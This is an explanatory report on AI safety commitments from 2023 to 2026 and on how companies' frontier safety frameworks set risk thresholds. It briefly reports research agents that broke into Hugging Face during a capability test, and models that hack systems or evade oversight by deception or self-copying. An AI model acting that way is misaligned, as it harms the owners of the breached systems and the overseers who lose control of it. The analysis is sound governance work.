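- Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

The commitment's title gives "bio" and "cyber" as examples of national security concerns. Chemical and radiological risks appear only in the list below it, and nuclear weapons do not appear in either. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes nuclear threats in its summary of the list, but its appendix quotes the list without them. The White House text gives no reason for the omission, though one possible reason is that a chatbot cannot supply the uranium or plutonium a weapon needs.

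The text adds that cyber capabilities also have defensive uses, so a developer might want to keep them in a system. The companies therefore promised to examine these capabilities but did not promise to remove them. They also made no promise about what they would do with any of their test results. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out at the time that nothing required a company to show the results to senior managers before they decided on a release.

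The commitments do not use the phrase "loss of control". The closest subjects they cover are self-replication and tool use, which concern what a model can do rather than what it is inclined to do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not copy any weights, so a test for self-replication could have missed the problem. A test of tool use might have caught it, depending on what the testers looked for. The companies also promised to advance research on interpretability, the study of how models reach their decisions, which could help explain such behaviour.

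### Stolen weights and faked media

To address weight theft, the companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and to match the insider protections they gave their most valuable trade secrets. This standard depends on how well a company already guards its secrets, so one with ordinary commercial security could keep the 2023 promise and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service. RAND's security levels, published the following year, are based instead on the attackers a company should be able to withstand.

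The promise also does not cover most tampering. An insider-threat programme might catch an employee who alters a model, but the companies did not commit to protecting their training data from poisoning by outsiders.

The companies that signed the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023 did not agree on when a developer should publish its model's weights. The White House's announcement said only that companies should release weights when they intend to and have considered the security risks. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a line-by-line commentary by researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre called this "a gaping hole". Meta had released its open-weight model Llama 2 the week of the announcement, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Ee and O'Brien were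 not surprised by the gap, because Meta published some of its most advanced models and most of the other signatories were reluctant to.

The White House text puts deceptive media under "trust" rather than security, although a cloned voice can be used for fraud. Companies promised to label AI-generated sound and images, but not text. Caleb Withers of CNAS thought this a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the time mainly produced text. He also warned that people who want to avoid detection can usually defeat a watermark by editing the content. The promise has no deadline and covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed a watermark, so a company that never finishes one does not have to label anything.

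### Which models the promises covered

Where the July text refers to particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The companies could therefore keep selling all the models they had already released without running the promised tests on them.

Tim Fist, also at CNAS, noted that the clause left out new models only as good as GPT-4, as well as specialised systems. The clause covered models that were more powerful "overall", but a drug-discovery system that proposes thousands of toxic molecules could be more dangerous to the public than a chatbot without being more powerful overall. Fist thought it would be important to regulate such systems, but nearly impossible to get voluntary promises from every organisation that could build them, because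 there were so many.

It is also unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of a model's release. If it means July 2023, the promises cover every later model that is more powerful than GPT-4. If it means the release date, they cover only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to test its models under them.

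The clause made little sense for the companies that joined in September, because most of them had no model near the frontier. The text they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. A company with modest models therefore has to test each improvement, while the commitments don't cover a weaker model released by a company that already has a very strong one. The September text also requires red-teaming only on those of the five subjects that are relevant to a model's abilities and use.

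Both versions tie red-teaming to major public releases. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so this promise would not have required OpenAI to test it. The attack also took place during a capability test, and the 2023 text does not cover how to run such tests safely.

### Why these risks came first

In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies then asked for a further meeting on cybersecurity threats, which the White House held. Ee and O'Brien add that senior cybersecurity officials worried about attackers using future models. Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, and Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. The government had already briefed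 the companies on this threat.

Fist pointed out that the companies also had a commercial reason to protect their weights. Promising to guard them against theft required little beyond what shareholders would want anyway, but a limit on open release would have changed Meta's business.

The case for addressing biological risks rested more on forecasts. Two senators had proposed a bill to examine whether advanced AI could help people develop biological weapons. On 25 July, four days after the companies signed, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that some steps in making such weapons involved knowledge that nobody could find on Google or in textbooks. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him as saying there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" and let many more people carry out large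 attacks. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported that senators from both parties shared his concern.

His deadline passed in July 2026. By then, Anthropic was taking precautions against this kind of help from Mythos 5, but no public trial has shown a model supplying everything a novice lacks. The evidence was even weaker in 2023. Withers cited the drug-discovery experiment and a system built on GPT-4 that planned and carried out chemistry experiments. These suggested that AI could be useful to a chemist but didn't measure what it could do for an amateur.

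Experts at the same hearing were also worried about control. Yoshua Bengio called for international cooperation to control AI development, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell said AI was harder to understand and control than other powerful technologies, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reports that Amodei ranked the dangers partly by timing, with bias in the short term and risks to humanity in the longer term. He thought the medium term, which included biological weapons, had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". The White House list fits this ranking fairly well, since it describes weapons and hacking in detail and covers control only through two abilities that companies could test. But Amodei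 spoke after the companies had signed, so his testimony shows what one signatory was thinking and does not prove why the White House chose the list.

### The G7, Bletchley and Seoul texts

Over the next ten months, governments and companies agreed on three more international texts. The G7 group of wealthy democracies issued a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. In November, the governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England adopted a joint declaration. Companies made new commitments in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul.

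| Risk | White House, July 2023 | G7 code | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul company commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | "Biotechnology" | Companies decide |
| Chemical and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Companies decide |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No | Companies decide |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Companies decide |
| Loss of control | Only self-replication and tool use | The same, plus models that train other models | "Issues of control" | Companies decide |
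| Theft of weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deceptive media | Sound and images | Yes, including disinformation | Yes, including disinformation | Sound and images |

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* reuses much of the White House wording. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* says that the code builds on the July commitments, which Inflection was one of the first seven companies to sign. The G7 governments added nuclear weapons and interference with critical infrastructure to the list of risks. They also added models that train other models, an early reference to what people now call automated AI R&D, and a "chain reaction" of harm from a single event that could affect an entire city or community, which describes a scale of damage without naming a cause.

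The G7 code is also broader on theft, recommending physical security and protection for algorithms, servers and datasets as well as weights. A company that followed it would protect some of the design knowledge that the White House text leaves exposed, and would make its training data harder to poison. But the code is guidance that organisations "may endorse", and Wang and colleagues note that companies signed the White House text but not the code.

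The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. It is a statement by governments and contains no promises by companies. It names fewer dangers than the G7 code but gives much more weight to loss of control. The governments divided the substantial risks of frontier AI into intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also included specialised systems with harmful capabilities, which the White House scope clause had left out.

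Ministers later told the UK Parliament that those attending the 2023 AI Safety Summit had found misuse, loss of control and possible leaps in capability "particularly pressing". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) report that participants discussing loss of control called for rigorous testing in secure environments and more work on how it could happen. The incidents of 2026 have since shown how important it is that test environments are actually secure.

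At Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose open models later came close to the frontier, were not among them.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024; archived copy) reaffirms most of the White House promises in a single paragraph, including those on weight security and labelling. The new part covers "severe risks" but does not name any. Each company agreed to decide for itself when a severe risk becomes "intolerable", explain how it set that threshold, give specific examples, and then assess how close its models were to that threshold. If a company could not bring a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy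 a model or system at all".

This promise is stronger than the White House text because it connects a test result to a decision, but its strength depends on the threshold. Two companies could build the same model and publish different thresholds, so that one would have to stop while the other carried on. Companies were to take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, but no government had a veto.

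At the same summit, governments gave examples of severe risks that the companies' text does not include. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes a separate statement in which 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for such risks. Their examples were AI systems that help with chemical or biological weapons and systems that evade human oversight, for instance through deception or by copying themselves.

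By March 2025, four more companies had joined the commitments and 12 companies in total had published a safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies ended up with similar lists of risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD account of an expert discussion, reports that developers often set thresholds for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. The similarity might reflect a shared view of the evidence, but companies also read and copy each other's policies.

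### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the White House commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 answers and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

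The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 92% | Eight companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company described what its model could do |
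| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all five subjects |
| Social benefit | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens to understand AI |
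| Outside reporting | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

Companies' average score for weight security was very low, though Wang and colleagues give two figures for it because they treat Palantir inconsistently. In the introduction, the average is 17% and Palantir is one of 11 companies that scored zero. In the results table, Palantir has full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies on zero. Among the main developers of frontier models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, Google and Amazon each earned one, and Meta earned none.

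The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the sixth commitment required them to publish anything. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves, and it would score zero. Some signatories also had few weights to protect, because they mostly used other companies' models. The 17% figure therefore suggests that the public could not tell, 17 months after the first companies signed, whether most of them had kept the promise. It is poor evidence that companies neglected security, though Anthropic's admission in August 2026 about the limits of its protections does point to a real weakness.

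It is harder to tell whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. But the first group included most of the frontier companies, which had more reason to test for dangerous abilities whether or not they signed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces.

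The vague wording also made scoring difficult. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty programme but did not say whether it covered its AI systems, so it got no point for outside reporting. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state precisely what counts as fulfilment, fit each company's role and require regular public reports.

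### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had been among the first to sign the early industry commitments in 2023, did not sign it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

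IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, a news agency report that quotes the accord, describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the process.

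The risks named in the accord are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. The last has no equivalent in the 2023 list. It closely matches what agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had done in tests that year, and it concerns a model's behaviour as well as its abilities. Because the controls apply during training, they could also cover a model that a company never plans to release. Neither IANS nor Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* mentions radiological weapons, theft of model weights, labelling or bias.

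The use of an outside auditor partly meets Fist's 2023 request for a way for companies to prove that they had done enough. He warned that doing something on paper in security is very different from doing it well enough to reduce the risk. But the auditor's report goes to the company's own board, and neither news account mentions a duty to publish it. A repeat of Wang and colleagues' study could therefore face the same lack of public evidence.

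The government has not been much more open about its own voluntary scheme. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump signed an order in June that lets agencies examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the administration reportedly completed the framework for these tests in August but declined to publish it.

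### Do voluntary promises lead to rules?

Critics objected from the start that nobody could enforce the 2023 commitments. EPIC, a privacy group, pointed out in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the White House had given no method for holding the companies to account, and called for enforceable rules. Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can make a company seem to be taking serious action when it has changed nothing. It may also reduce the pressure for legislation. Ee and O'Brien thought in 2023 that the commitments could become either a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

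The White House presented the promises as temporary, calling them "only a first step" towards binding obligations and saying that managing the risks would require new laws. The companies signed quickly, about two months after the May meeting, and Fist thought that the seven included most of the organisations able to build a frontier model. Because the technology was changing within months, imperfect promises from nearly all the leading developers had some value while Congress debated.

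The commitments have also lasted. When Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, he left the companies' commitments in place. The G7 code and the Seoul commitments reused parts of their wording, and the Seoul commitments led more companies to publish safety policies. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds some continuity between the 2023 commitments and Trump's June order, although the order explicitly contrasts his approach with Biden's. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the White House commitments among the existing building blocks for national rules.

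This history supports the claim that the promises helped prepare for later rules, at least by giving officials and companies a common list of dangers. It does not prove that the rules would have come later or been weaker without the promises. OpenAI also has an interest in new rules that resemble what it already does. Little has changed since 2023 on the central criticism, that a company can break a voluntary promise without penalty. The new accord is more detailed about who checks a company's work but less definite about legislation. In 2023 the White House wrote that AI "will require new laws", whereas the 2026 text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

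## How companies decide which risks to track

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies agreed to set their own thresholds for severe risks. Most leading developers now do this in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks the company tracks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Because these frameworks cover only severe risks, other misuse is handled elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, has a separate usage policy for other abuse of its products. A listed risk can delay or stop a model, so companies have commercial as well as safety reasons to care which risks they list.

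### From many dangers to a short list

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how members of the industry body choose which risks to track. All six members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published frameworks.

Companies start with threat modelling. Analysts may begin with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes the financial markets, and work out which steps a model could make easier. They may also begin with something a model does well, such as finding flaws in code, and work out what harm could follow. They fill in the details with forecasts, expert surveys, tabletop exercises and the history of similar technologies. The result should be a scenario specific enough to test, such as a model helping people of low or moderate skill make a known chemical weapon, rather than a broad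 category like "chemical weapons".

Many scenarios don't need a company's strictest measures. The Forum gives four features of those that do:

- Heightened marginal risk compared with existing tools, such as search engines.
- Severity and scale, meaning serious harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- A credible pathway from the model to the disaster, even if the disaster is unlikely.
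- Speed or irreversibility, meaning that the harm could happen at once or that nobody could undo it.

In one scenario, someone with a science degree but no laboratory experience uses a chatbot to make and release a known contagious virus. This pathway is long but credible. The scenario clearly has the second feature, because an epidemic could kill huge numbers of people, and it has the fourth, because nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading.

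Marginal risk is the hardest to establish. AI helped novices write protocols in AISI's tests, but it gave no clear gain in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Companies include the scenario without waiting for proof because the models keep improving and the harm would be great.

AI makes fraud with a cloned voice easier, and the pathway is clearly credible, since criminals already use it. But each theft is small, and a bank can sometimes reverse the payment. Thousands of such thefts could still add up to billions of dollars, so judging risks by the four features favours single disasters over harms that build up gradually.

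Companies also have no agreed numerical threshold for severity. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites for comparison, reserves "catastrophic" for events that kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company deliberately adopts no legal definition of the term and deals with the lower legal thresholds in separate documents.

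The Forum sees a consensus emerging around three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last includes systems that act against people's intentions and systems that automate AI research. There is less agreement on this third domain, partly because it has no historical precedent and no established way to assess it. Even among the Forum's own members, the consensus meant only that each covered at least two of the three.

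### The capability and the safeguards

Companies typically use two thresholds in sequence. The first, an enabling capability threshold, is a level of ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. When a model reaches it, the company applies a second threshold, for acceptable development or deployment, to decide whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough to release the model or continue training it.

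In the virus scenario, a model reaches the capability threshold when it can significantly help a person with basic technical training. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached this threshold. The company's planned safeguards for such models include classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also checks which customers should be exempt from the classifiers, pays people who find ways around them, and protects the models' weights against theft.

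Anthropic's recommended standard for release requires a developer to make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to cover both people who use the product and people who steal the model's weights. A model fails the standard if anyone can bypass its safeguards with a trick posted online, even if those safeguards otherwise block nearly all dangerous requests and the model's measured abilities haven't changed.

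This "if-then" structure lets a company plan for dangers that no current model poses without paying for all the safeguards now. The second threshold, however, is much harder for outsiders to check. Evaluators can repeat a test of what a model knows about viruses, but judging whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, in OpenAI's phrase, also requires guessing how hard attackers will try and how well society would cope.

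### Fixed baselines and risk creep

A company also has to choose a baseline to compare its model with. A fixed baseline is the set of tools that existed at one date, such as 2023, while a marginal baseline is whatever is available now, including competitors' models.

A marginal baseline can hide a gradual increase in danger, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 1%, and companies refuse to release any model that adds more than 0.5 percentage points. If ten models each add 0.2 points, they all pass, but the yearly chance triples to 3%. With a fixed baseline, the companies would have stopped at the third model, because the first three together add 0.6 points.

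A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. If an open-weight model already gives attackers the same help, a company that withholds its own model loses customers and does little to make the public safer. The Forum also warns that a company may be unable to keep to a fixed standard while its competitors use weaker safeguards.

Many companies mix the two approaches. OpenAI compares the help its models give with biological and chemical weapons to what the tools of 2021 could provide, but it may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google has written that whether it adopts some measures may depend on whether others do. Microsoft includes existing open-weight models in its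 baseline, and Meta looks for "net new" outcomes that existing tools could not produce.

When Anthropic assesses how much a model helps with new weapons, it compares the model's help with what would be available in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. It can still use marginal risk, the risk that its own actions add, to justify going ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high. If this reasoning plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. The extra approval makes the marginal argument harder to use, but everyone who approves it is still part of Anthropic's governance.

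### Six companies' lists

METR updated its comparison of the frameworks in December 2025 and found that the most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI R&D. The table uses METR's comparison for Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and later documents for changes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Company and date | Risks tracked | Levels | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
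| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated R&D | One threshold for each risk, including CB-1 and CB-2 for weapons | Safeguards planned for each threshold and regular risk reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025, with a rewrite announced in August 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | High, Critical | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
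| Google DeepMind, September 2025, amended April 2026 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning R&D, misalignment | Critical capability levels, tracked capability levels | Safeguards in proportion to severity, with conditions for halting release or development |
| Meta, as of December 2025 | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | Moderate, High, Critical | At Critical, stop development if Meta cannot reduce the risk |
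| Microsoft, as of December 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy including AI R&D | Low, Medium, High, Critical | Safeguards and release decisions that depend on the level, with conditions for halting release or development |
| xAI, as of December 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Numerical thresholds on tests | Safeguards, with conditions for halting release |

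In its system cards, Anthropic calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare experts whose skills are now the main obstacle to making such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. With the model's help, this team could design and deploy the weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that only slightly speeds up an expert's work would not reach the threshold.

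OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, for every risk category it tracks. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. Critical means that it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer or synthesise a threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

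Companies use the same words for different levels of danger. Microsoft would rate a model Critical if it greatly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and use a known biological weapon. OpenAI's closest category, which covers help to novices with known weapons, is High. A model that Microsoft rates Critical is therefore not necessarily more dangerous than one that OpenAI rates High.

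Meta's rating also depends on how it plans to release a model. The same model could pose an acceptable risk if it runs only on Meta's own servers and an unacceptable one if anyone can download its weights. The other frameworks deal with this mainly through their second threshold.

Google DeepMind (2025) designed its critical capability levels to identify threats that need the strictest controls. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels in some domains. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation on its list, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own in 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

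Anthropic's current table of capability thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the risks covered by the company's 2025 policy. Anthropic still tests its models for hacking ability, and it restricted Mythos Preview because of that model's skill at hacking. A company may therefore take a risk seriously without setting a formal threshold for it, but outsiders then have no published level to judge its decisions against.

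OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains a second list of risks, for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) introduced the framework in May to explain how its practices fit the requirements of California and the EU, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks as in the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework has no tier for manipulation, but it tracks AI self-improvement as a separate category, which the legal framework does not. Because the second list serves a legal purpose, these differences don't mean that OpenAI changed its mind about the dangers.

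### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra shows that a risk category can change a company's behaviour before anyone is sure a model belongs in it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still unreleased. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests.

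OpenAI's rules for a Critical model apply during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet its strengthened controls. The company had therefore started treating the model as potentially Critical without waiting for a final rating.

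On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the company's largest planned run. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that used about 20% more computing power. These measures followed both the Astra tests and the Hugging Face breach, and a different research model was responsible for most of that attack. The pause therefore can't be attributed entirely to the Critical category.

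OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating on 1 September, in a post called *Path to Astra*. It was the first of the company's models to reach that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities. On 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, it began a wider release with safeguards that made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests.

The release was consistent with the two thresholds. Astra's Critical rating meant that it had reached the capability threshold, and OpenAI then decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. The speed is less reassuring, because OpenAI designed, tested and evaluated those safeguards in under a month. It was also judging its own product, as Anthropic did with its weapons tests.

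The case also suggests that models may reach even a very high threshold fairly soon. After the 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the Critical threshold for cyber as one that "sounds extremely high". OpenAI put a model in that category less than a year and a half later.

The same commentator thought that misuse of hacking abilities was relatively low-stakes for models that a company runs on its own servers, because small abuses would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. That argument is reasonable for released products, but it does not cover the Hugging Face breach, which mostly involved an unreleased model. Safeguards during development, which OpenAI requires for models at its Critical level, address that gap if they work.

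By August, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, after both the breach and the Astra finding, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Updating a policy after new evidence makes sense, but a company that revises its rules as a model approaches the highest level could also make them easier to satisfy. Outsiders can tell whether OpenAI has done this only by comparing the new definitions with the old ones.

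### Anthropic's rewrite and the pledge to pause

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version that no longer included this commitment in its unilateral form.

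Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends security at about RAND's SL4 for a model that reaches CB-2, but does not promise to meet that standard alone. It also publishes safety goals and risk reports every three to six months. It describes the goals as public targets it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

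Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay. One applies if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its threshold for automated AI R&D) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would then delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. This promise may seldom apply, because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic has also made commitments for cases where it is confident that other developers are following the same recommendations.

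Critics see the change as a serious retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, who had criticised the company over a leaked draft bill, listed the loss of unilateral commitments to slow or stop among its failings. Amodei answered by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos. These actions are evidence that the company will sometimes accept a loss, but they do not replace a public rule, set in advance, for when it will stop.

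The old pledge was also less absolute than its summary suggests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Anthropic could already reconsider its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised to keep stronger safeguards than that competitor and to argue for regulation. The rewrite therefore made this existing exception a central principle.

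Anthropic later delayed a model even though its old pledge was no longer in place. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted better protection for model weights and more work on alignment. The delay weakens the claim that Anthropic will slow down only if a written rule forces it to, though the company could have chosen not to delay.

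In November, Anthropic declared that it had reached its threshold for automated AI R&D. The threshold is met if a model replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects progress to double in speed, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year's progress equals the gain from a ninefold increase in effective computing power, a year at double speed would equal the gain from an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

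*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In a system card from the day before, the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the new Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

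Outside evidence gives the decision some support. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. The threshold uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly, but the finding still makes it less likely that the decision was purely precautionary.

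For models at this level, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, pursue ambitious security projects and have at least one outside expert review its risk reports. Reaching the threshold does not automatically require the company to stop, so its most demanding category now mainly triggers more monitoring and disclosure.

### A study that graded the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, then all at the non-profit SaferAI, gave reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores.

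Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling". This means much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting practices that a competitor already uses.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
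|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies scored low on identifying risks, and most scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown dangers. They tended to start with familiar categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and had no defined process for finding others. An industry report from the Forum recommends monitoring how people use released models and consulting experts in other fields, but companies are not obliged to do either.

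No company scored 25% or more for stating how much risk it would accept. Their policies use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving a measure that an outsider could check. For loss of control, companies mostly described open research questions rather than specific safeguards. Many policies let a company "consider" a pause without requiring one, and several measure risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

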